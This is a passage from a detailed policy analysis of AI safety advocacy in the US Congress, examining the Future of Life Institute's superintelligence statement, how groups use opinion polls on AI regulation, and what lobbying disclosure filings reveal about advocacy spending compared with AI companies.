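The most obvious weakness of FLI's text is that it sets no clear threshold for superintelligence. The preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch release says "most". Years of development could separate the two. Gizmodo treated superintelligence as another name for artificial general intelligence, which many companies expect to reach before superintelligence. A developer also may not know before training a model whether it will meet any of these definitions.

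Sanders and Casar had the same difficulty defining superintelligence. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which some existing models arguably do already. By the time they unveiled the bill later in September, the definition required an AI to exceed human performance across most domains, or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. President Trump added to the confusion that week by telling the United Nations that his government would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in its documents.

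A member of Congress deciding whether to endorse the statement in 2025 had to guess which products the ban would cover, though FLI could fairly reply that a 30-word statement cannot settle a legal definition and that Congress often leaves such details to an agency.

Russell offered a softer reading in a comment released with the statement. He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers thought might cause human extinction, and wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." His description was close to García Martínez's pitch to parliamentarians and avoided the talk of a ban that had gone badly for Green-Lowe in Congress.

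Russell's description fits the first condition much better than the second, public buy-in, which is not a safety measure. Under the statement, a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would remain illegal if people didn't want it. In the same release, Tegmark undercut Russell's softer reading by saying that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. A congressional office that supported the statement on Russell's terms might soon have been described as favouring a ban.

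Others object that a prohibition would sacrifice the benefits of AI. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake", arguing that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs. He was criticising the bill, but his argument also applies to the statement. FLI replies that specialised tools can deliver those benefits without superintelligence. This is convincing for a program that designs drugs, but less so for the general-purpose models that people now use as tools, because companies hope to develop those same models into superintelligence.

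Enforcement is harder still, because inspectors have no instrument that detects an approaching superintelligence. They can measure a building's power supply, and the Sanders data-centre bill defines its targets partly by a capacity above 20 megawatts combined with very dense or liquid-cooled equipment. A workable ban on superintelligence would probably have to restrict chips or large training runs, as MIRI proposes, and would then also restrict many projects that pose no such danger. FLI asked for a "verifiable" pause in 2023 but dropped the word "verifiable" in 2025.

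One objection was that, without verification, the United States could stop developing superintelligence while China continued. Tegmark had faced this objection in 2023, when he told the Washington Examiner that industry lobbyists were using China to shape the debate. In the Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, he said he worried about a Chinese attack on Taiwan or the United States but thought the development of superintelligence at home deserved equal concern. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, replied more fully in *Control Inversion*, a study released about a month after the statement. He argued that a superintelligence would take power away from whoever built it, so the first country to succeed would gain nothing.

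Aguirre's reply depends on superintelligence being uncontrollable. If it is, neither country has a reason to race, but many supporters of the race doubt that it is. A legislator who thought engineers had even a moderate chance of controlling it might prefer American engineers to try first. Casar addressed this worry at FLI's assembly by arguing that American restrictions would show other governments that the United States was serious about a treaty. The restrictions might do so, but China could also accept the advantage they gave it without signing a treaty.

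There is no agreed way to measure the public buy-in required to lift the ban. FLI released a national poll on the day of the launch but did not say how much support would be enough or how long it would have to last.

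## Opinion polls as an argument to legislators

By the end of 2025, campaigners could quote several polls to Congress, including the national poll that FLI released with its October statement. Polls have an advantage over constituent mail because they also cover the great majority of Americans, who never write to Congress about AI.

### From a question to a "key stat"

An organisation that wants to influence policy pays for a poll or runs one itself, then picks one or two of the dozens of resulting figures for a press release. Campaigners copy these into leaflets and meeting notes, usually without the poll questions.

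Daniel Colson runs both the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a polling body, and a lobbying group. In January 2025, AIPI asked 1,228 people twelve questions in a poll for Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* opened with one of the results, that 73 per cent supported mandatory safety measures and government approval before release. Colson told Transformer that politicians could decide against their constituents' wishes, but "it's very important that they know their constituents very much want this."

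The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has also polled voters where members of Congress have most reason to worry about re-election. In toss-up House districts, 81 per cent of voters preferred guardrails on AI and 8 per cent preferred no regulation, according to AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. The results were almost identical in states with competitive Senate races.

By April 2026 the 73 per cent figure had reached Alon Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), a volunteer's four-page handout for congressional offices. Its first page has four poll results, all from 2025:

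- 97 per cent agree that AI should be subject to safety rules and regulations (Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project);
- 80 per cent support safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (the same poll);
- 73 per cent support mandatory government approval before deployment (AIPI);
- 64 per cent say that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe (FLI).

*Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a companion document for the visitor's own use, puts the 97 per cent first in a list of "key stats to drop". It suggests bringing up public support about 15 minutes into the meeting, after explaining the danger and before making the request. By then the staffer may be wondering what the member would risk by agreeing, and evidence of a large majority in favour helps address that concern.

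The handout's main requests are that national security agencies prohibit the most dangerous AI, including superintelligence, and that the United States support an international treaty prohibiting it. The four poll results all suggest that Americans want AI kept under control, but a careful staffer would want to know whether respondents wanted a prohibition.

### What Gallup and AIPI asked

Gallup ran its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 97 per cent of adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. When asked who should write the rules, 54 per cent chose the US government, 53 per cent chose companies working together, and 16 per cent chose each company writing its own. People could evidently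 choose more than one answer, since the total exceeds 100 per cent. The 97 per cent therefore includes people who would be content with industry standards, so a company lobbying against a federal law could also quote that figure.

Asked to choose between two priorities, 80 per cent of respondents said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9 per cent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure.

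Torres's summary of this result leaves out "maintain" and "data security". Both omissions matter because some respondents may have been thinking of stolen personal data, and those who want to maintain rules may assume that adequate ones already exist. Elsewhere on the same page, Torres tells congressional offices that there are no federal safety requirements for AI development. Vigers and Lall acknowledge that the poll did not cover which rules people wanted to maintain.

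The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording of the question that produced the 73 per cent figure. Under "safety mandates", companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. They could release a model only after a government oversight board certified that they had properly accounted for extreme risks, such as its use to create bioweapons or launch cyberattacks. Torres describes this policy fairly, but he doesn't mention that the only alternative was "no regulation", under which users would bear all the responsibility. Seven per cent chose no regulation, and 20 per cent were unsure.

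The same people also chose between safety mandates and a temporary ban on building AI systems larger than any in existence. The ban would last until research had shown that more powerful models would be safe. They preferred mandates by 58 per cent to 20. Torres omitted this result, although it came closest of any in the poll to testing his own request. Transformer's article also omitted it but reported that people preferred the ban to no regulation by 48 per cent to 18.

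AIPI's ban would have stopped the next generation of ordinary chatbots, while Torres wants to prohibit only the most dangerous systems. Some people who rejected AIPI's ban might accept his.

### Two results of 64 per cent

Two different questions in FLI's poll of Americans produced the same figure, 64 per cent, so two differing reports of the poll are both right. Torres writes that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe, while Axios reported that 64 per cent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI.

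*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports on the survey, which covered 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers thought such systems could arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matched human experts, and that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. They then rated lists of possible benefits and risks as reasons for or against development.

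Asked how companies should develop superhuman AI, 30 per cent of respondents said that nobody should ever build it. About 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette calls these two groups, 64 per cent in total, "not bought in". Another 16 per cent were happy with normal business processes or with development as quickly as possible. By this measure, the United States was far from the public buy-in that FLI demands in its statement.

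The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73 per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Respondents could support or oppose each of several approaches, and at least 37 per cent must have supported both of these, though AI development cannot be slow and paused at the same time. Among people who work on AI and machine learning, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52 per cent also supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

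Such answers may be reasonable, since someone who judges each approach separately may find several of them better than what is happening now. But a legislator usually has to pick one, and this question doesn't show which approach the public would choose.

Some respondents seem to have been confused. Sixty-six per cent called "potential extinction of humanity" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23 per cent called it a bad reason. A few of the 23 per cent may have considered extinction too unlikely to worry about, but others probably misread the negative wording.

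FLI also points out that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can do, 72 per cent did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49 per cent of the lowest scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who believes these things has a reason to want safeguards, so the choice of questions partly explains the link.

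The cheat sheet stretches the result furthest by putting "64% support" beside the request that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence prohibit superintelligence. Bryson Gillette reports no question about any of the three. Respondents most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations to make decisions about superhuman AI.

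### Other pollsters and other wordings

Organisations with no campaign against superintelligence also found large majorities for regulation. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes an August poll with Reuters in which 68 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety, and 67 per cent thought AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The latter view is close to the extinction-risk groups' central worry, though respondents may have had less drastic consequences in mind.

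For *Industry regulation* (2025), YouGov asked the same question about 42 industries. Of those asked about AI, 71 per cent wanted more regulation, including 50 per cent who wanted much more. Nearly as many, 69 per cent, wanted more regulation of pharmaceuticals, one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country. People who want more regulation of an industry may know little about the rules it already has.

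Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, published a poll by the Bullfinch Group that posed a harder trade-off than Gallup's. In the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 54 per cent wanted more government oversight even if AI progress was slower, and 23 per cent wanted faster progress even with less oversight. Oversight led by 31 points, compared with 71 in Gallup's poll. The word "more" probably explains much of the difference, because Bullfinch asked about expanding the government's role, while Gallup asked only about maintaining rules.

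*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, examined whether support for a proposed requirement survived criticism. The requirement was that AI programs pass tests before making important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents read five arguments for it and five against. Each opposing argument convinced a majority. The most successful, which 69 per cent found convincing, was that federal officials might build their own political bias into the tests. At the end, 79 per cent still favoured the requirement.

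This is better evidence of settled support than any of Torres's four figures, because people had already heard what a lobbyist might tell them. However, the poll was about testing new AI programs for decisions such as lending and hiring, and the tests would cover bias and privacy, among other things. A member of Congress could quote it in support of audits like those CAIP wanted, but it is not evidence that people support a ban on superintelligence.

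| Pollster | Dates in 2025 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 19–21 January | 1,228 web respondents | Safety mandates or no regulation | 73% to 7% |
| Gallup | April–May | National sample of adults | Maintain safety rules or develop AI as quickly as possible | 80% to 9% |
| Program for Public Consultation | 30 July–7 August | 1,202 adults | Required tests for AI that makes important decisions | 79% for, 20% against |
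| YouGov | 25–27 August | 1,108 adult citizens | More or less regulation of AI | 71% more, 7% less |
| Bullfinch Group | 6–11 September | 2,000 adults | More oversight or faster progress | 54% to 23% |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October | 2,000 adults | How companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once safe |

Support for caution changed little when pollsters mentioned China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In Gallup's poll, 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 per cent must therefore have wanted both American leadership and safety rules that might slow development. Advocates could have used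 this figure to answer the objection about China in congressional offices, where it was more relevant than the 97 per cent.

Hearing an argument against regulation had only a small effect on respondents in AIPI's January poll. When AIPI asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies without giving arguments, 68 per cent supported them and 9 per cent opposed them. It then gave both sides' arguments, including the objection that burdensome regulation would deter innovation, and support fell to 64 per cent while opposition rose to 15 per cent. The argument in favour mentioned protecting AI from China, which may have limited the shift.

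Changing the alternative had a much larger effect. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) repeated its three choices about regulation in a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mandates or no regulation | 73% to 7% | 78% to 8% |
| Safety mandates or a temporary ban | 58% to 20% | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 48% to 18% | 63% to 17% |

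The two samples differ, and AIPI changed its description of the mandates, so small changes between the years mean little. But within the June poll, support for the ban fell from 63 per cent to 21 per cent when people could choose mandates instead. AIPI interprets the 63 per cent more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition.

The highest numbers in that poll came from statements that people could only agree or disagree with. Of those polled, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys, and neither of these included a drawback. The second is still fairly close to FLI's demand, so a campaigner describing support for stopping AI development could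 cite either 82 or 21 per cent from the same poll.

The polls support CAIP's demand better than any other group's. Its audit bill closely resembles the mandates that AIPI described to respondents in January 2025, since both would let a government body block unsafe releases. ControlAI and FLI can fairly claim that most Americans distrust the race to superintelligence, but they have much weaker evidence that the public would choose a ban over strict regulation.

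### Support without priority

Legislators also want to know whether the issue will affect how anyone votes. Pollsters can gauge this by asking people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, or to pick their main concerns from a list. A poll that starts by asking about AI has already put the subject in the respondent's mind.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the online magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Some 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. About 2 per cent did both, so about nine in ten of those who expected AI to cause extinction considered at least two other issues more important.

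Many poll respondents who said they were worried about extinction may not have believed in the risk the way they believe their rent will go up. Others might expect extinction to be far off, or think politicians can do nothing about it. Each of these explanations weakens the argument of an advocate who tells a congressional office that voters are worried about extinction, because worried voters who vote on something else put no pressure on the member.

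AI probably did not rank much higher in 2025, when people seem to have been slightly less concerned about it. In AIPI's polls, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 50 per cent in January 2025 to 56 per cent in June 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 25 per cent to 18. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) also records declining optimism about AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

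Voters seem much more concerned about AI when pollsters ask directly how urgent it is. In May 2026, 40 per cent of voters told Fox News that it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 per cent called it very urgent. Fox's respondents didn't have to rank AI against the cost of living or health care. In AIPI's June poll, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue.

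Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's results with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make voters give AI more weight. Green-Lowe had expected much the same of Congress. They may already have been proved right, since all of these polls predate that summer's hacking by AI agents.

### Whether polls move legislators

Political scientists have some evidence that polls can change how legislators vote. In an experiment published in 2011, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people in New Mexico about a spending proposal before the state legislature. They then sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results from their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

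Polls could help congressional offices understand their constituents. In a 2019 study, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staffers and found that the staffers systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more distorted perceptions. This strengthens the case for bringing polls to meetings, since technology companies and their allies lobby the same staffers.

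But legislators may not look at poll results. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited more than 2,000 American legislators to consult an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11 per cent opened it, and they were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents believed. A visitor who shows a staffer a number in person at least makes sure that the staffer sees it.

National polls are also a poor substitute for the district results that Butler and Nickerson used. A sample of 2,000 Americans includes fewer than five people from the average House district, and polling 400 people in every district would take 174,000 interviews. AIPI's survey of toss-up districts comes closer to what a member needs, but it gives one figure for the whole group, so a member can still believe that her own district is different. Statistical models can estimate opinion in a single district from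 a large national survey, though a sceptical member might trust an estimate less than a poll of her own voters.

Senator Sanders quoted the October statement in his data-centre bill, but not the poll that FLI released with it. If a member quoted one of these polls, that would be weak evidence that the poll had influenced them, because politicians readily quote polls that agree with them. It would be much stronger evidence if a member who had opposed AI regulation changed position after seeing results from her own district.

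Several groups also used polls in the fight over state AI laws. This was simpler because Congress was considering a specific proposal, so advocates could ask voters directly whether they wanted it. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, only 16 per cent wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

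## What lobbying disclosures show and leave out

The groups choose which counts of their meetings and messages to publish, but they have less choice about lobbying reports. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), organisations that pay people to lobby Congress must register and file quarterly reports, which the House and Senate put online. Each organisation fills in its own form and needs to give only a good-faith estimate of its costs, but a deliberate falsehood can break federal law.

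### Who has to register

According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbyist is someone who:

- receives pay for the work;
- makes more than one lobbying contact for an employer or client;
- spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that employer or client on lobbying activities over any three-month period.

An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For a lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from a single client. Both amounts rose with inflation at the start of 2025.

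A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a covered official about legislation, federal policy or a few related subjects. Covered officials include members of Congress and the people who work for them or for committees, so a meeting with a junior aide counts just as a meeting with a senator does. A request for an appointment doesn't count unless the person making it also tries to persuade the official. Lobbying activities also include the research and planning behind a contact. Someone who spent one day a week writing briefing papers and then discussed them with two staffers would therefore be a lobbyist.

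Because the 20 per cent test applies to each person separately, a group can do a fair amount of lobbying without registering. The U.S. House of Representatives gives the example of two lawyers with the same client. One contacts officials but spends 15 per cent of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25 per cent of his time for the client on lobbying but doesn't contact any officials. Neither is a lobbyist under the law, so their firm doesn't have to register for that client, however much it earns.

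An unpaid PauseAI volunteer isn't a lobbyist either, even after a dozen visits to her senator's office. Nate Soares could advise Representative Sherman on a bill and brief Senator Sanders without becoming a lobbyist, as long as lobbying took up less than a fifth of his working time. But ControlAI employed the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time people to brief offices. If they asked for legislation at those briefings, their salaries alone would probably exceed the threshold of $16,000 a quarter, or $64,000 a year.

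A registered organisation must file a report, called an LD-2, within 20 days of the end of each quarter. It must give its total spending and, for each general subject, the specific issues and bill numbers, the lobbyists involved, and the chambers of Congress or federal agencies they contacted. It doesn't have to name any member, committee or staffer. An organisation writes "Senate" whether it met one aide or all 100 senators, and doesn't give the dates or number of meetings. An LD-2 therefore cannot confirm CAIP's 406 meetings or ControlAI's 90 offices.

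The form also has no field for whether an organisation supports or opposes a bill. The *Lobbying Report* (2026) of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an AI safety group outside the nine, lists the GAIN AI Act among seven bills. A chip company trying to stop that bill would list it the same way.

### Encode's report for April to June 2025

Encode filed its report for the second quarter on 21 July 2025, the last day allowed, because the 20th was a Sunday. It had been registered since 1 March. The report gives total expenses of $50,000 and names two lobbyists, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, with no earlier government post listed for either. It has four entries:

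| General subject | Bills and provisions | Lobbyists | Bodies contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | S. 2296 (NDAA): DARPA's AI reliability programme; rules on weapons of mass destruction in procurement | Gandhi, Billen | DARPA, House, Senate |
| Government issues | H.R. 1 (One Big Beautiful Bill Act): federal and state roles in governing AI, digital infrastructure grants, preemption | Gandhi | Senate |
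| Law enforcement | S. 146 (TAKE IT DOWN Act): duties to remove images, and funding | Gandhi | House |
| Science and technology | H.R. 1: preemption; H.R. 633 and S. 146: AI provisions | Billen | House, Senate |

The defence entry is the most informative, because it gives two specific aims and shows that Encode approached the agency as well as Congress. Encode has claimed credit for language telling DARPA to prioritise AI reliability, and the report is good evidence that it lobbied on that subject. But that language was in the Senate's defence spending bill, whereas Encode's report listed the NDAA, a separate bill. The report doesn't show who wrote the language or whom Encode met.

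The entry for law enforcement lists only the House, which makes sense because the Senate had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in February and the House had yet to vote. The science entry covers three bills and both chambers, so a reader can't tell whether Billen discussed preemption with the House, the Senate or both.

Encode's report mentions preemption twice, both times in neutral wording about "provisions related to" it. Encode opposed preemption, a federal block on state AI laws, but a company that wanted one could have filed the same words. The report does not mention extinction or superintelligence, so a database search for those terms would miss Encode, even though the report mentions weapons of mass destruction, which are plainly a catastrophic risk.

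The $50,000 in Encode's quarterly report covers all four entries, and the report doesn't divide it between defence research, state laws and sexual deepfakes. Organisations round to the nearest $10,000, so the true figure was probably between $45,000 and $55,000. Some websites divide such totals themselves. For its rankings of issues, congress.wiki splits each filing's total equally among the issues in it. That method would assign $12,500 to each of Encode's four entries, including the one on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, even though the act became law halfway through the quarter.

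Encode listed no affiliated organisations, but it may still have had large donors. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a review by Congress's audit office, explains that lobbyists must identify affiliates that contribute more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter. An affiliate must also help to plan or supervise the work. A foundation that only gives money doesn't have to be listed, so the reports seldom show who is paying.

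### CAIP's doubtful total

CAIP reported spending more on lobbying than Encode. According to Legis1, a website that summarises lobbying data, CAIP spent $77,591 from January to March 2025 and $74,165 from April to June, when it was running out of money. Its three lobbyists were Green-Lowe, Kate Forscey and Brian Waldrip, who had worked in the House for more than 16 years. If they kept up the average of 53 meetings a quarter implied by CAIP's own count, the group spent between $1,400 and $1,500 on each meeting, including preparation.

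Legis1 also reports that CAIP spent $483,720 in total, over nine filings since December 2023. This figure is doubtful because the same page credits Forscey with eight filings worth $531,720, and eight of CAIP's filings can't be worth more than all nine. A quarter later, Legis1 gives $531,720 as CAIP's total since 2024, although adding the new quarter to the earlier total would give $557,885.

Nine filings is also too many for the period. Only six quarters ended between December 2023 and March 2025, and CAIP's initial registration would bring the number to seven. The other two may be corrected versions of earlier reports, in which case Legis1 may have counted the same spending twice. Over six quarters, $483,720 averages about $80,600 a quarter, more than CAIP reported for early 2025, when it had just reached its full staff of ten. CAIP may have lobbied more in 2024, but it is safer to say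 that it spent about half a million dollars than to repeat the exact sum.

The extra filings could also have come from an outside firm. Legis1 describes all of CAIP's lobbying as in-house, but ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists a client with almost the same name and different lobbyists, including a former chief of staff to two House members. If this was CAIP under a longer name, the group once hired professional lobbyists, and a search for its usual name would not find them.

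CAIP's lobbying reports contain little about its main proposal, the Responsible AI Act, which was the group's own model text and had no bill number to report. Its early filings mention one bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, but labels on AI-generated content have little to do with catastrophic risk. By 2025 the group was describing its subject as "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence", which was accurate but did not mention mandatory audits.

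### AIPN and its hired lobbyists

AIPN and Skyline Capitol, a firm it hired, were both open about superintelligence in their filings. Skyline's registration with the U.S. Senate lists as lobbyists Chris Stewart, a Republican who represented Utah in the House until 2023, and two of his former aides. Hiring people with connections in Congress is easier for a small group than building those connections itself, and it helps explain how AIPN arranged dinners with members when other groups mostly met staffers.

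AIPN also lobbied through its own staff. According to Legis1, it reported $264,000 for the first nine months of 2025, including $124,000 for July to September. Skyline reported $85,000 from AIPN over the same nine months. Congress.wiki gives a total of $130,000 for four filings, so Skyline apparently reported another $45,000 by the end of the year. Adding Skyline's fees to AIPN's own spending could count the same money twice, because an organisation with in-house lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its total.

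AIPN's own registration took effect on 15 April 2025, more than a year after it says it started lobbying. It may have stayed below the registration thresholds until then. Starr describes the group's work educating lawmakers about AGI as separate from its lobbying for particular safeguards, and a group that starts with education may have little to disclose.

AIPN's lobbying operation had grown by the following spring. Starr's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers January to March, lists 14 bills on subjects from chip smuggling to whistleblowers, along with a request for federal funding for research on AI alignment and control. It names six lobbyists, all of whom previously worked in Congress. Three of them work for Skyline, although under the official guidance organisations should name only their in-house lobbyists. A researcher who added up the names in AIPN's and Skyline's reports could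 therefore count these three people twice.

| Filer | Period in 2025 | Reported spending | Lobbyists | Bills or subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | January–March | $77,591 | 3 | Catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI |
| CAIP | April–June | $74,165 | 3 | Same |
| Encode | April–June | $50,000 | 2 | NDAA, One Big Beautiful Bill Act, TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| AIPN | To end of June | $140,000 | 6 by early 2026 | Testing, transparency, liability, readiness for advanced AI |
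| AIPN | July–September | $124,000 | As above | Same |
| Skyline Capitol for AIPN (probably included in AIPN's sums) | To end of September | $85,000 | 3 | Uncontrolled superintelligence |

The 2025 totals for the other six groups are unclear, though this doesn't mean that any of them failed to file. ARI was probably the largest spender among them. Its report for July to September 2024, submitted by Doug Calidas, who ran its government affairs, lists $230,000 in spending (U.S. Senate, 2024). That is about three times what CAIP spent in early 2025, and it covered a much broader agenda.

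### Comparison with AI companies

April to June 2025 allows the fairest comparison, since CAIP, Encode and AIPN were all lobbying then. Together they reported at most about $264,000. *The Batch*'s publisher, DeepLearning.AI, took the technology companies' annual totals from Bloomberg for *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Dividing those totals by four gives a typical quarter:

| Company | Lobbying in 2025, all subjects | Average quarter | Ratio to the three groups |
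|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $6.57 million | 25 to 1 |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | $4.47 million | 17 to 1 |
| Alphabet | $13.10 million | $3.28 million | 12 to 1 |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | $2.34 million | 9 to 1 |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.23 million | 5 to 1 |

Including the other groups would narrow the gap. If all nine had spent as much as ARI apparently did in late 2024, they would have reported $2.07 million a quarter, more than Nvidia and about a third as much as Meta. That figure is almost certainly far too high, because Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* found that groups concerned with AI governance typically spend in the "low six figures or less" per year. Meta thus outspent the nine groups by between three and 25 to one, probably nearer the upper end.

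However, Meta's total also covers its lobbying on taxes, competition and children's safety online, while nearly all of the three groups' spending concerned AI. In *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier notes that large technology firms are hard to categorise because they sell such a range of products. Totals from secondary sources aren't perfectly reliable, even for well-known companies. Truthout puts Microsoft's 2025 lobbying spending at $10.1 million, about 8 per cent more than Bloomberg does.

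OpenAI and Anthropic are more relevant opponents, or sometimes allies, because both are trying to build the systems the groups want to restrict. Their lobbying was growing quickly. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that the two companies spent millions in the first quarter of 2026 and that each set a record, so each had spent less in every quarter of 2025. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that David Sacks accused Anthropic of hiring liberal staffers to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda." Whether or not that accusation is fair, not all of Anthropic's spending should be counted as lobbying against regulation.

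Bloomberg Government put AI lobbying across all industries at a record $130 million in 2025. The three groups' spending from April to June was about 0.8 per cent of the quarterly average for that total. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* finds that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all those registered, reported working on AI at least once that year. Most of them represented companies. The count treats someone who mentioned data centres in one report the same as Green-Lowe, who worked on AI full time, so it exaggerates how many people in Washington were arguing about AI every day. Still, it suggests that a staffer who had met CAIP would also have heard from many companies.

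### Work that the reports miss

The LDA's definition of lobbying excludes grassroots campaigns, which were a large part of the groups' work. The U.S. House of Representatives gives the example of a company that plans a campaign for a new road and buys advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company must report the cost of the plan if its federal lobbyists will use it, but not the cost of the advertisements. By the same reasoning, ControlAI could help its supporters send 160,000 messages and leave the cost of sending them out of an LD-2.

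Charities have another option that could lead two groups doing the same work for the same money to report very different totals. A 501(c)(3) may use the tax law's definition of lobbying, but its total must then include grassroots campaigns and lobbying of state governments. PauseAI US could therefore report the cost of mobilising its volunteers if it registered and chose this method. Encode, a 501(c)(4), used the LDA's own definition.

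Educational meetings are harder to classify. An adviser who explains to an aide how companies train AI systems, and asks for nothing, may not have made a lobbying contact. If she also asks the aide to support a bill, she has, and the hours she spent preparing count too. Many of the groups' meetings probably fell between these two cases, including those where Orpheus brought policy ideas but no bill.

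Lobbying disclosures show even less about fellowships. Some nonprofits help place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, where they advise members and work on bills. Under the LDA, a person who does an employee's job in an office is a covered official, so a lobbyist who talks to a fellow has made a lobbying contact. But paying for the fellow isn't itself a lobbying contact, even if the fellow then does more to shape a bill than any visitor. An organisation that wanted Congress to understand AI might sensibly choose to fund a fellow for a year rather than hold hundreds of half-hour meetings, but it would then look inactive in LD-2 reports.

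### Sums and bill lists that mislead

Rounding makes some reports overstate an organisation's lobbying, especially when the sums are small. A firm that earned $5,700 from a client reports $10,000, which is 75 per cent more than it earned. CAIP seems to have reported exact dollar amounts, which the rules do not require.

The official guidance also lets an organisation that lobbies from a Washington office report that office's whole budget instead of keeping detailed accounts. The total would then include rent and the salaries of staff who answer journalists or write research papers. A larger sum might therefore reflect simpler bookkeeping rather than more meetings.

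Lists of bills can be out of date. Roskam's *Lobbying Report* (2026), a filing on security for AI research, covers part of 2025 but lists about 20 measures from the previous Congress, including an AI accountability bill of 2023. All of them had died by January 2025, so nobody could have been trying to pass them in their old form. The lobbyist may have copied the list from an earlier report. In a milder example, Encode's report lists the Senate's defence bill as S. 2296, a number the bill got only in mid-July, after the quarter had ended, so Encode must have added it when filling in the form.

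These errors make the mention of a bill weak evidence of effort. A group might have spent three months on one clause, or listed the bill because an aide brought it up once. Reports are more useful for checking a claim a group has made elsewhere, as with Encode and DARPA, than for finding out who worked hardest on a bill.

### Whether spending predicts results

Congress passed none of the groups' larger demands, and the comparison with Meta would be enough to explain this if money decided policy. The Brennan Center, a liberal policy institute, argues that the industry's spending was "already paying dividends" in 2025, noting that much of the White House's AI Action Plan echoed AI lobbyists' talking points. But Trump revoked Biden's AI order so quickly that he may have agreed with the companies before any lobbying.

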